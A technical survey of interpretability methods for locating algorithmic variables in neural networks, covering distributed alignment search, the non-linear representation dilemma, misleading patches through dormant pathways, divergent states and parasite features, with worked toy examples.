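Before 2023, researchers looked for the site that carries a variable by trying one group of neurons after another. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a rotation instead.

1. Choose an algorithm, one of its variables $X$, a layer of the network and a number of dimensions $k$.
2. Draw many pairs of base and source inputs. For each pair, run the algorithm on the base input with $X$ copied from the source, and record its answer as the training label.
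3. Run the network on both inputs to get the vectors $h_b$ and $h_s$ at the chosen layer.
4. Rotate both vectors with a matrix $R$, replace the first $k$ coordinates of the rotated base vector with those of the source vector, and rotate back.
5. Let the later layers finish the computation, and compare the network's answer with the label.
6. Adjust $R$ by gradient descent to make the label more probable, while keeping the network's weights and the algorithm fixed.

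If $P_k$ is the matrix that keeps the first $k$ coordinates and sets the others to zero, the altered vector is

$$h^* = h_b + R^\top P_k R\,(h_s-h_b),$$

and the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(R)=\sum_{(b,s)}\mathrm{CE}\big(L_{h\leftarrow h^*}(b),\; H_{X\leftarrow s}(b)\big).$$

$\mathrm{CE}$ is the cross-entropy, which is small when the network gives the label a high probability. To align several variables at once, the method gives each its own block of rotated coordinates and its own source input. The researcher still has to choose the layer and $k$, the number of coordinates to swap. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) removed the need to choose $k$ by learning it, and applied the method to the language model Alpaca.

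Geiger, Wu and colleagues first tested DAS on small networks that they had trained on the equality task, with random vectors in place of 0s and 1s. The networks solved the task perfectly. The table gives the best IIA for three algorithms that would also solve it perfectly.

| Intermediate variables in the algorithm | DAS, layer 1 | DAS, layer 2 | DAS, layer 3 | Whole neurons, layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
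| whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| whether the first pair matches | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| which object comes first | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The two comparisons can be found in a rotation of layer 1, but not in whole neurons. The IIA near 0.5 for the first object is about chance when there are two possible answers, so there is no sign that the network stores that object as a separate variable. The fall towards 0.5 in the later layers would be expected if the network had already combined the comparisons into the answer. These accuracies are somewhat inflated because they come from the pairs used in training and the best of three training runs. The search can also succeed for the wrong reasons, through what *Parasite Features* (2026) calls "spurious pathways".

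A second experiment shows that an IIA of 100% can be ambiguous even when it is genuine. Geiger, Wu and colleagues studied a version of BERT trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car" in place of "taxi". Negation reverses the direction of the implication, so "The people are not playing sitars" doesn't imply that they are not playing instruments. The algorithm has one variable for whether the first word implies the second and one for negation. At layer 9, DAS aligned both variables with an IIA of 100%.

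The researchers then searched inside the subspace they had found for the word relation. A second rotation identified the first word with an IIA of up to 98%, so the subspace apparently held the two words rather than their relation. Copying it changed the answer correctly because the later layers received both words and could work out the relation from them. The same check on the equality network gave an IIA of about 50%, so that network does seem to store the comparison itself. I think this check should be routine, since the swaps alone did not distinguish the two cases.

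### What an accuracy below 100% can mean

An IIA of 70% may result from a wrong alignment even if the algorithm is right. Copying only $a_1$ in the hand-built equality network gave an IIA of 69%, although that network implements the algorithm exactly.

The network itself may also make a mistake. Suppose it implements the equality algorithm, except that it produces the internal value for a match on one mismatched pair and so gives the wrong answer. A more complicated algorithm that includes this error would fit perfectly. Geiger, Harding and Icard note that the simpler algorithm may still be the better explanation, because it allows us to say that the network misrepresented the pair. On many accounts, something counts as a representation only if it can be wrong.

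More troubling, the algorithm may describe the network on some inputs but not others. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, studied this in a copy of GPT-2 small trained to add three numbers $X$, $Y$ and $Z$, each from 1 to 10. They considered seven algorithms, each with one intermediate variable: one of the three numbers, the sum of two of them, or the sum of all three. In each layer, they used DAS to look for a 256-dimensional subspace carrying each algorithm's variable.

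Up to layer 4, the three numbers could be found separately. By layer 11, only the total could be found. In between, only the algorithm that stores the total was fully accurate. Among the partial sums, $X+Y$ was the most accurate, probably because the network has access to $X$ but not $Z$ when it processes $Y$. The algorithm that stores the total had an IIA of 100% at every layer, but this shows very little because its only intermediate variable is the answer. The result shows only that the subspace carries whatever determines the output, which copying a whole layer would also have shown.

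Pîslar and colleagues propose combining algorithms by assigning each input to one of them. A combined model might add $X$ and $Y$ first when $X$ is at most 3, add $Y$ and $Z$ first when $X$ is between 4 and 6, and specify no intermediate steps otherwise. The "strength" of the hypothesis is the share of inputs assigned to an algorithm with intermediate steps, and IIA measures its faithfulness. Assigning every input to the algorithm without intermediate steps gives perfect faithfulness but zero strength.

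The procedure for finding the assignment tests each algorithm on every pair of inputs in both directions. For each algorithm, it then ranks the inputs by how many of their swaps succeed and adds them to the algorithm's group one by one while the group's average accuracy stays above a chosen threshold. The algorithm with the largest group keeps its inputs, and the procedure repeats on the rest.

The gains were clearest in a second task, evaluating logical expressions such as "not (X and not Y)", which has 64 possible inputs. At layer 10, the single algorithms covered at most about half of the inputs with perfect accuracy, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. At an accuracy threshold of 80%, the single algorithms already covered every input, so combining them added nothing.

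Part of this gain may come from selection, because the procedure chooses the groups using the same swaps that it later scores, and with only two possible answers some swaps succeed by luck. It also scores only swaps between inputs in the same group, so it doesn't test what happens when the base and source inputs belong to different algorithms. A group chosen this way need not follow any rule that a person could state. The combined model might therefore fit well without explaining when the network uses each algorithm.

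*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) focuses on finding that rule. It divides the inputs into those on which an algorithm's swaps succeed and those on which they fail, then looks for what distinguishes the two sets. The difference can point to a distinction the algorithm lacks or an intermediate variable the researcher had not considered. In a small logic task, repeating the procedure recovered a high-level algorithm from scratch.

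## Which mappings between network and algorithm should count

The definition of causal abstraction lets a researcher transform a network's states with any invertible function before matching them to an algorithm's variables. The function can be as simple as a rotation, but with enough freedom in choosing it, almost any network can appear to implement almost any algorithm. Philosophers encountered a version of this problem long before anyone looked for algorithms in trained networks.

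### Rocks that run programs

Suppose a program passes through the states A, B, A, C and stops. A rock warming in the sun passes through four temperatures in four minutes. If we match the first and third temperatures to A, the second to B and the fourth to C, the rock has gone through the program's states in the right order. The philosophers Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) made arguments of this kind famous. If implementing a computation requires only such a mapping, almost every object implements almost every computation, and saying that a brain runs a particular algorithm is uninformative.

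The rock qualifies only because the mapping has to meet so few conditions. The mapping covers a single run, so it doesn't specify what the rock would have done on another input. It also treats the program's state as one undivided item, so any temperature can stand for any state. In 1996, David Chalmers replied by describing a computation as an automaton whose state is a list of components. A physical system implements the automaton only if it divides into matching parts that affect one another as the components do. The rock has no separate part for each component, so it doesn't implement the automaton.

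Geiger, Harding and Icard present causal abstraction as a precise version of this reply, since it expresses "matching causal structure" as an equation about interventions. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the equation rules out almost nothing if the re-description can be any invertible function.

### Any algorithm in any network

Their theorem covers every algorithm that solves a task and every network that meets five assumptions. For each such pair, some invertible re-description of the network's layers makes the algorithm predict the result of every interchange intervention correctly. This includes interventions that copy values from runs that already contain copied values. The assumptions are:

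- One can number all possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and digital images, but not of inputs made of arbitrary real numbers.
- Different inputs always lead to different states, at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random starting weights has this property with probability 1, if its arithmetic is exact.
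- At every layer, each possible answer has some state that would make the remaining layers give it. Some language models may be unable to produce a few of their tokens, but this seems rare.
- The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm a coordinate of its own, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one coordinate to spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

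The proof constructs the re-description one layer at a time. Because the inputs form a list, the states that can occur at a layer also form a list, and there are enough real numbers to give each state its own. The map writes a state's number into every coordinate. In a layer with three coordinates, for example, state number 17 becomes (17, 17, 17). Any one coordinate then identifies the whole state, including the input and the value of every variable in the algorithm, so a researcher can match any variable to any coordinate.

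Suppose the first coordinate stands for a variable $X$, and the experimenter copies it from run 42 into run 17. No normal run produces the result, (42, 17, 17), so the map can still turn it back into any state. The 42 determines the value of $X$ and the 17s determine everything else, so together they fix the answer the algorithm would give after the swap. By the third assumption, some state makes the later layers give that answer, and infinitely many do, because a slight change to the state leaves the answer the same. Each mixture can therefore have its own state, which keeps the map invertible, and the network gives the predicted answer every time.

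Almost all of the computation here happens in the map. It identifies both inputs, computes what the algorithm would output, and returns a state that makes the network produce that output. The assumption that the network solves the task is needed for runs without a swap, where the map has to return the original state and so can't change the network's output.

Sutter and colleagues describe their construction as an extreme form of overfitting. Their proof shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it by training on a limited number of examples.

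### What trained maps achieve

To test how well training works in practice, Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation in distributed alignment search with a reversible residual network, a small neural network with an exact inverse. Adding or widening layers makes this non-linear map more powerful. The researchers scored it on interventions held out from training.

They began with the equality task. With a rotation, they found the familiar pattern: the comparison of each pair is easy to locate in the early layers and hard to locate in the third. With the non-linear map, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was close to 100% at every layer, which removed the evidence that the network merges the two comparisons while computing the answer. The most powerful map also reached over 80% on a network with random weights, where chance is about 50%.

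For one algorithm, whose only intermediate variable is the identity of the first object, IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map. The low score came from a limit on the map rather than on the theorem. When Sutter and colleagues trained the non-linear map on only 1,000 interventions, it got more than 99% of those right, but on the full set of 1.28 million it never got above 55%. The hidden states still contained the information, since no two of 1.28 million inputs gave the same hidden state. But inputs with the same results on both comparisons had very similar hidden states. At the third layer, the closest of these hidden states were about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.015 for the closest ones from inputs whose results differed. A map has to magnify these differences to recover the first object, and this one probably lacked the capacity.

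Sutter and colleagues also tested four Pythia language models, with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, on the name task. Their algorithm uses one intermediate variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then answers with the other name. Only the two larger models learn the task. Yet the non-linear map aligned the algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised models of all four sizes. It also aligned the algorithm with the trained 31M and 70M models, which can't do the task, though less accurately than before training. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the states of these small models become concentrated in a few directions late in training, which makes the information harder to extract.

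If a network fails at a task but gives the right answers after an intervention, the intervention must be helping it. The 410M model began to do the task at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map had near-perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) at every checkpoint, even before training. The accuracy of a rotation rose roughly in line with the model's own performance.

A more powerful map can fit at least as well as a weaker one, so researchers can't use accuracy alone to decide when to stop adding power. But a weak map may miss a variable that the network stores in a complicated way. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who use probes had the same argument earlier, because a powerful probe can learn to compute a variable it is supposed to read, and they never agreed on a solution.

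### Neurons only

The narrowest rule allows no re-description, so every variable must have its own set of neurons. This blocks the construction in the proof, which relies on the mapping to do the computation. But it also rejects networks that plainly qualify, such as the trained equality network, which keeps its two comparisons separate along tilted axes. Later layers can use the comparisons in that form just as well as if each had its own neurons.

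The rule does have some indirect support. Sutter and colleagues cite Andrej Karpathy's 2015 demonstration that a single neuron in a language model can carry meaningful information, and later studies that found outlier activations in particular neurons.

These are good reasons to start a search with neurons, but they do not justify the rule, which requires each variable to be held entirely in its own set of neurons. They concern only what a single neuron does, and a neuron with one clear function can still carry parts of two variables. For example, a neuron that responds to women's first names carries part of the answer to "is this a name?" and part of the answer to "is this person a woman?", so copying its activation would change both variables. Similarly, if a neuron signals one thing when positive and another when negative, its activation holds two variables, and no assignment of whole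 neurons can separate them.

### Rotations and other linear maps

The best evidence for rotations comes from networks whose algorithm the experimenters had chosen themselves. The input has three pairs of objects. Let $P$, $Q$ and $R$ stand for whether the first, second and third pairs match. The correct output is

$$(P \wedge Q)\vee(Q\wedge R) \;=\; Q\wedge(P\vee R),$$

where $\wedge$ is "and" and $\vee$ is "or". The two sides give the same answers but suggest different intermediate variables. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to store $P\wedge Q$ and $Q\wedge R$ in its second layer, and another to store $Q$ and $P\vee R$ there. They then tested both algorithms on both networks.

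| Variables built into the network | Variables tested | IIA, rotation | IIA, non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| $P\wedge Q$ and $Q\wedge R$ | the same | about 1.00 | about 1.00 |
| $P\wedge Q$ and $Q\wedge R$ | $Q$ and $P\vee R$ | about 0.75 | close to 1.00 |
| $Q$ and $P\vee R$ | the same | about 1.00 | about 1.00 |
| $Q$ and $P\vee R$ | $P\wedge Q$ and $Q\wedge R$ | about 0.65 | about 1.00 |

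Rotations distinguished the right algorithm from the wrong one, but the non-linear map did not. The test was easy for rotations, though, because training had placed each variable in a fixed set of neurons. It shows that a rotation can't fit every algorithm, but not that a rotation would find whatever algorithm a network develops by itself. For example, some small recurrent networks store a sequence of symbols by using a vector's direction for the symbol and its length for the position, and a rotation can't separate the two. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no variable that a pretrained language model stores non-linearly, although some variables need more than one dimension.

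Rotations are also narrower than linear maps in general. Suppose a network keeps two variables $u$ and $v$ in a state of two numbers, $h = (u+v,\; v)$. The directions for $u$ and $v$ are 45 degrees apart, and later layers can recover $u$ as $h_1-h_2$. To replace $u$ and leave $v$ alone, an experimenter has to read along $(1,-1)$ and write along $(1,0)$. A rotation always writes along the direction that it reads, so no rotation can make this replacement exactly. An invertible matrix $A$ can, through

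$$h^* = h_b + A^{-1}P_kA\,(h_s-h_b),$$

where $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the base and source states and $P_k$ keeps the first $k$ coordinates. Here $A$ turns $h$ into $(h_1-h_2,\;h_2)$, which is $(u, v)$, and $k=1$. With $u=0, v=1$ in the base run and $u=1, v=0$ in the source run, the swap turns $(1,1)$ into $(2,1)$, which is exactly the state for $u=1, v=1$.

Researchers have some reason to trust linear maps, because most of a network's reading operations begin by multiplying the state by a matrix, so later components can read linearly stored information directly. But this is an assumption about networks that the theory of causal abstraction doesn't supply. It also makes the evidence somewhat circular, since a researcher who allows only linear maps can't treat their success as proof that networks store information linearly. Linear maps can also mislead because copying a subspace can itself create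 an effect.

### Limits on complexity

A researcher could limit the complexity of non-linear maps instead of ruling them out. In the 410M Pythia model, maps with one or two layers reached perfect alignment only later in training, while the eight-layer map did so from the start. A limit of two layers would therefore have separated the trained model from the randomly initialized one.

The theory gives no reason to set the limit at two layers, however, and the right limit would change with the network, the task and the amount of training data. The algorithm that stores the first object failed at 1.28 million interventions and succeeded at 1,000 with the same kind of map and the same kind of network, so a low score may reflect only what the map can fit. A sensible practice is to train the same map on an untrained copy of the network and report both scores. For the eight-layer map on the name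 task, the two scores are about equal, so its IIA is not evidence of anything the model learned.

### Generalisation to new inputs

Geiger, Harding and Icard propose a different solution. They accept that, with unrestricted maps, a network implements every algorithm the theorem covers. The map gives an experimenter complete control over the network in the algorithm's terms, and on their view of causation, implementation requires nothing more. They also see some value in the theorem, since its proof shows how to obtain this control. But implementation in this minimal sense need not explain anything. A good explanation should predict what the system will do in untested cases or after further training.

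Their example is a child who solves the equality task with shapes and faces. If the child compares each pair and then compares the results, we should expect the child to succeed with arrows too, provided the child can tell up from down. If the child fails with arrows, "whether the pair matches" was the wrong name for the variable. A mapping that uses states foreign to how the system works gives no basis for predicting how the child will do with arrows.

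In their main experiments on the name task, Sutter and colleagues tested the maps on new sentences that reused names from training. When they tested on new names instead, even the complex map showed no alignment in the random 410M model. In the trained model, it still aligned perfectly, and a rotation did reasonably well. The map for the random model had evidently depended on the particular names in its training data.

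This result supports the proposal, but "unseen inputs" is too vague. The random network passed on unseen sentences and failed on unseen names, so researchers have to specify which kind of unseen input a claim covers. Generalisation also doesn't always single out one algorithm. In the experiment with $P$, $Q$ and $R$, the non-linear map fitted both algorithms on interventions that it had not seen, although the experimenters had trained the network to use only one of them. Those new inputs came from the same distribution as the old ones. A more demanding change might have separated the two algorithms, but Sutter and colleagues did not test one.

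### Keeping blocks apart

All these rules are for evaluating a map fitted to a particular algorithm. One could instead learn the coordinates without reference to any algorithm and match variables to them afterwards. Under suitable assumptions, several methods can do this by dividing a representation into blocks of coordinates. Two training runs then recover the same blocks, though the order of the blocks and the coordinates within each may differ. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, asked whether an abstraction that gives each variable its own block still holds despite these differences.

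It does, and they found the exact limit. An invertible map $T$ preserves every abstraction of this kind if and only if

$$T = \sigma\circ \mathrm{Diag}\big(D^{(1)},\dots,D^{(B)}\big),$$

where each $D^{(b)}$ is any invertible function of block $b$ alone and $\sigma$ rearranges the coordinates. The researcher has to update the match between blocks and variables accordingly. Any other map breaks at least one such abstraction, though it may leave a particular one intact.

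The smallest example has two variables, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1 and each a block by itself. The map replaces $x_1$ with $y_1 = x_1\oplus x_2$, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and keeps $y_2=x_2$. This loses no information, but the intervention "set $x_1$ to 0" becomes "set $y_1$ to the current value of $y_2$", which depends on the state instead of setting a variable to a constant. Recovering $x_1$ also takes both new coordinates, so the two variables are no longer stored in separate coordinates.

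The theorem implies that a map should be judged by whether it mixes blocks rather than by how non-linear it is. A highly non-linear function does no harm if it acts within one block, but even a simple rotation can if it mixes two. The construction that Sutter and colleagues use is an extreme case of mixing, because every new coordinate depends on the entire state.

However, the theorem takes the blocks and the abstraction as given, so it can't show that the network uses those blocks. The supporting experiment is also small. Zaghw and colleagues trained eleven autoencoders, networks that compress data and then reconstruct it, on synthetic data with two known blocks. They excluded six that reconstructed the data too poorly. With the other five, they changed a concept in one autoencoder, translated the edit to the other four, and compared the output with the correct result. The normalised error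 was at most 0.012, about one and a half times the autoencoders' ordinary reconstruction error of about 0.008. The autoencoders' design also matched the way the data had been generated, an advantage nobody has with a language model.

### Which interventions count

Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit, $M^*$, for which the answer depends on what counts as an intervention. The equality algorithm has two intermediate variables, $B_1$ and $B_2$, which record whether each pair matches. $M^*$ also has two intermediate variables. $D_1$ records whether the first pair matches, and $D_2$ is the final answer, which the circuit computes directly from all four inputs. The output copies $D_2$, so $D_1$ has no effect on it.

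An invertible map turns $M^*$ into the equality algorithm. Let $B_1=D_1$, and let $B_2$ be 1 if $D_1=D_2$ and 0 otherwise. With the same inputs as for the hand-built network, $(1,1,1,0)$ as the base and $(0,1,0,0)$ as the source, the algorithm answers "same relation" after a swap of $B_1$.

| Copied from the source run | $D_1, D_2$ | Output of $M^*$ |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1, 0 | different |
| $D_1$ | 0, 0 | different |
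| $B_1$, using the map | 0, 1 | same |

Copying $D_1$ does nothing. Copying $B_1$ works because the map also changes $D_2$, which is the answer. $M^*$ implements the algorithm if interventions may include operations that rewrite $D_2$ whenever someone sets $B_1$, but not if they may only overwrite the circuit's own variables. The map is the mixing map that Zaghw and colleagues use as their counterexample, except that the variables are in a different order and 0 and 1 are swapped.

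Geiger, Harding and Icard accept $M^*$ as an implementation in their minimal sense, because the more elaborate operations still behave like ordinary interventions. An experimenter can change $B_1$ without disturbing $B_2$, and can make the two changes in either order. They agree that something seems wrong with this verdict, but they think the intuition is about what makes a good explanation. Their position is coherent, but it means that "the network implements this algorithm" can be true even when the variable, as the network stores it, has no influence on the answer.

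The set of inputs can also mislead, even without any re-description. Suppose a network has two inputs, $X_1$ and $X_2$. It copies $X_1$ into an intermediate variable $X_3$, outputs $X_3$, and ignores $X_2$. Suppose also that the two inputs always agree in the data, so the only cases are $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. An algorithm that copies its one input to an intermediate variable, and then to its output, can be mapped onto this network by matching its input to $X_2$, its intermediate variable to $X_3$ and its output to the network's output. Every test succeeds. For example, setting the intermediate variable to 1 on the input $(0,0)$ produces an output of 1 in both the network and the algorithm. The mapping uses only single variables, so it satisfies even the neurons-only rule, but it treats $X_2$ as the cause of the output when the cause is $X_1$. On the input $(1,0)$, the algorithm predicts 0 and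 the network outputs 1.

One could restrict the claim to cases where $X_1=X_2$. Its predictions would then be correct, but it would still attribute to $X_2$ an effect that belongs to $X_1$. Testing more inputs exposes this mistake but can't rule out others, because for any set of tested inputs one can construct another network that behaves identically on all of them and differently elsewhere. Researchers therefore have to assume something about the untested cases, and they should state that assumption.

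The name task has this kind of coincidence, because in ordinary sentences the repeated name is also the subject of the last clause. Swapping states between such sentences can't show whether a state holds the repeated name or the subject, so an experimenter also needs sentences in which both names occur twice.

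## Interventions that create the effect they report

Restricting alignment maps to rotations rules out the construction that fits any algorithm to any network. But patching along a single direction can still change the output through a pathway the network does not use on ordinary inputs, and the resulting score may look the same as one from a genuine finding.

### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, use a network with three hidden units to illustrate the problem. On an input $x$, the units hold $(x, 0, x)$ and the output is $2h_2 + h_3 = x$, so the signal travels through $h_3$. Unit $h_1$ is disconnected, meaning it has no outgoing weight and so cannot affect the output. Unit $h_2$ is dormant, meaning it is 0 on every input but would change the output if set to another value.

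Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, with hidden states $h_b$ and $h_s$. An experimenter can copy the value of one unit from $h_s$ into $h_b$, or copy the component along the diagonal $d = (1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ between $h_1$ and $h_2$, using $h^* = h_b + \big(d\cdot(h_s-h_b)\big)\,d$.

| Copied from the source run | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_1$ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
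| $h_2$ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_3$ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| the diagonal of $h_1$ and $h_2$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Copying along the diagonal works as well as copying $h_3$, although copying $h_1$ or $h_2$ alone has no effect. The two runs differ by 4 in $h_1$, and copying along the diagonal adds 2 to both $h_1$ and $h_2$. The output changes because of the 2 added to $h_2$, which is normally dormant, even though the difference between the runs came from $h_1$, which is disconnected from the output.

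Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 small on the name task. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to train one direction for the position of the repeated name, in the neurons of an MLP block between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. Earlier work found that this block contributes little. Its output matrix turns 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activations have no effect on what the block writes. The table gives the share of the logit difference between the right and wrong names that each patch removed.

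| Copied in the MLP block | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| all neurons | −8% |
| the trained direction | 46.7% |
| only the part of that direction that the output matrix reads | 13.5% |

Intervening on the whole MLP block slightly helped the right answer, while intervening on one direction inside it removed almost half of the logit difference. Most of that effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues dropped the part of the direction that the output matrix ignores. A direction trained on the residual stream, however, removed 140.7% of the difference, and still removed 127.5% without its ignored part, so they accept it as faithful. They expect misleading directions in most MLP blocks that lie between two communicating components, because the neuron activations always have many ignored dimensions that can combine with a dormant one.

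Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, answer that a direction isn't unfaithful just because later layers ignore part of it. Inputs produce whatever states the earlier layers give them, and nothing forces those states to avoid the ignored dimensions. In the three-unit network, even $h_3$ has an ignored part:

$$(0,0,1) = (0,-0.4,0.8) + (0,0.4,0.2).$$

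The output weights $(0,2,1)$ map the first vector on the right to 0. Wu and colleagues calculate that copying along the other vector has only 20% of the effect of copying $h_3$, so the test would reject the unit that plainly carries the signal.

The 20% comes from using the shortened vector without rescaling it to length 1. With rescaling, the patch has the full effect, but so does a patch along the misleading diagonal, because the output depends on only one direction and both patches copy along it. Without rescaling, the diagonal keeps 40% of the effect and so looks better than $h_3$. The test therefore cannot distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues note that rotating the hidden layer makes the diagonal and $h_3$ swap roles. They think the distinction is real in a transformer, where such a rotation would have to mix the neurons of an MLP block with the residual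 stream.

Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from GPT-2. The trained MLP direction changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues consider the fall in logit difference more informative, because several components contribute to the answer and three contributions of this size would flip it. The two groups largely agree on where the information is, however. Wu and colleagues also found almost no information about name position in the MLP block. It appeared mostly when the attention heads of the same layer wrote to the residual stream, where interchange intervention accuracy rose from about 11% to 69% across the layer. The groups still disagree about whether a direction that changes the output from a place the network does not use is an illusion or a fact about the network's latent structure. Its effect is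 a fact about what the network can do, but it does not support the claim that the block carries the name's position on ordinary inputs.

### States that ordinary inputs never produce

The diagonal patch puts the three-unit network in the state $(3,2,1)$, which no input can produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call such states divergent and show that they are hard to avoid. If the ordinary states fill a disc of radius 1, copying the first coordinate of $(1,0)$ into $(0,1)$ gives $(1,1)$, which lies outside the disc. Copying coordinates can produce states outside almost any shape except a box whose sides run parallel to those coordinates. In language models, Grant and colleagues found that states moved away from their ordinary distribution under DAS, under adding the average difference between two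 classes, and under replacing a state with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder (a network that re-expresses a state as a few active features).

A divergent state may be harmless. If the next weight matrix $W$ sends a change $v$ to zero, then $W(h+v)=Wh$ and the rest of the computation stays the same. If a later layer depends only on the sign of a coordinate, an unusual magnitude doesn't matter either. But a change that doesn't affect the final answer may still alter an intermediate layer, which matters if the claim is about that layer.

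For the harmful kind, Grant and colleagues give an example with a state $(a,b,c,d)$ and three units:

$$u_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(0.75a+0.25b+0.5d-0.5),\quad u_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(b-0.5),\quad u_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-c-d).$$

The network answers "A" if any unit is positive and "B" otherwise. The average state for A minus the average state for B is $(0.5,0.5,0,-0.5)$, and the experimenter adds this difference to a B state.

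| State | $u_1, u_2, u_3$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A input: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | A |
| A input: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | A |
| B input: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | B |
| B input: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | B |
| first B input plus the difference: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | A |

The patch gives the intended answer only because it activates $u_3$, which is inactive on every ordinary input. Moving the patched state to the nearest mixture of the two A states, $(0.5,0.5,1,0)$, deactivates all three units and changes the answer back to B. A divergent state can also leave the answer unchanged on the tested prompts but change it in another context, and nobody can test every context.

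One remedy is to train the alignment map with an extra penalty that pulls each patched state towards the average of ordinary states with the same variable values. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. But the penalty applies equally to harmless and harmful divergence, and Grant and colleagues had no general method for telling them apart.

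Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, made it possible to score such methods by planting hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. Each pathway unit fires only above a threshold that no benchmark prompt reaches, so the model's answers stay the same until someone patches it. Rerunning a successful patch with the pathways switched off shows whether the patch depended on them. The tasks were choosing "is" or "are" to match a subject and choosing "he" or "she".

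Liu and Chen score each detector by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen success through a planted pathway as more suspicious than a randomly chosen other success, so 0.5 is chance. Two measures of how far the patched state lies from ordinary states scored 0.21 to 0.46 on the "he" or "she" task, worse than chance. They suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change was enough to trigger a planted pathway, while a genuine success often needed a larger one. Distance at the patched site is therefore a poor test of whether a successful patch used the network's own mechanism.

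A downstream test did better. It reruns the patch while holding every later MLP neuron within the range it shows on ordinary inputs with the same answer, and measures how much of the decision disappears. It scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed single neurons out of their normal range, which is what the test is meant to detect. The harder case, where each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, is more informative. There the score on the three larger models fell to between 0.39 and 0.70. Comparing whole patterns of activation with similar ordinary ones raised it to between 0.73 and 0.85 in most of those cases, but it stayed at chance on the "he" or "she" task in Qwen.

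Training makes the problem worse. When the planted pathways involved out-of-range neurons and were present during training, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes on the "he" or "she" task relied mainly on them. In GPT-2 small, a penalty on unusual downstream activity cut this share from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when the researchers barred DAS from the subspace that carried the real signal, most of the remaining successes came from planted pathways even with the penalty.

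In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard patches depended heavily on out-of-range neurons, except with a restricted form of DAS in Qwen2.5-7B, where the share was about 30% on the "is" or "are" task. The low figures rule out only pathways that rely on out-of-range neurons. In the models with planted pathways, the same measure detected 80% to 94% of the successes that relied on such neurons, but at most 2.6% of those that relied on unusual combinations.

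### Parasite features

A patch can also mislead by combining two directions that the network uses for unrelated purposes. *Parasite Features* (2026) gives the example of a model that handles gender and grammatical number separately. An experimenter tests the absurd rule that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "the woman next to the counter are".

To see how the test can succeed, suppose a state has two coordinates, $g$ for gender (−1 for "man", 1 for "woman") and $n$ for number, and the model outputs a plural verb when $n$ is positive. Both subjects are singular, so both have $n=-1$. An invertible linear map can express the state in the coordinates $g+n$ and $g$ instead. The experimenter copies $g+n$ from the run on "woman" into the run on "man" and leaves $g$ in that run unchanged.

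| | $g$ | $n$ | $g+n$ | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "man" (base) | −1 | −1 | −2 | singular |
| "woman" (source) | 1 | −1 | 0 | singular |
| "man" with $g+n$ copied | −1 | 1 | 0 | plural |

The gender difference has moved the number coordinate, although the model never connects gender and number. A patch along a fixed direction at 45 degrees would move $n$ only from −1 to 0, because it would also write half the change into $g$. Rotations can therefore find parasite features too, but under stricter conditions.

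The theorem for linear maps has three conditions. Some direction must separate the two input classes, with every state more than $p$ from zero on its own side. Some other direction must steer the output, with the output settled once a state lies more than $q$ from zero on either side. Finally, the states must satisfy

$$2pa > r\,(m+q).$$

Here $a$ is the smallest distance between any state and the steering threshold, $m$ is the largest absolute value of any state's coordinate along the steering direction, and $r$ is the largest difference between two states of one class along the separating direction. The map has to amplify the difference between classes enough to push a state across the threshold, and the inequality ensures that it does not do so when both inputs belong to the same class. The steering and separating directions may be orthogonal and unrelated in meaning.

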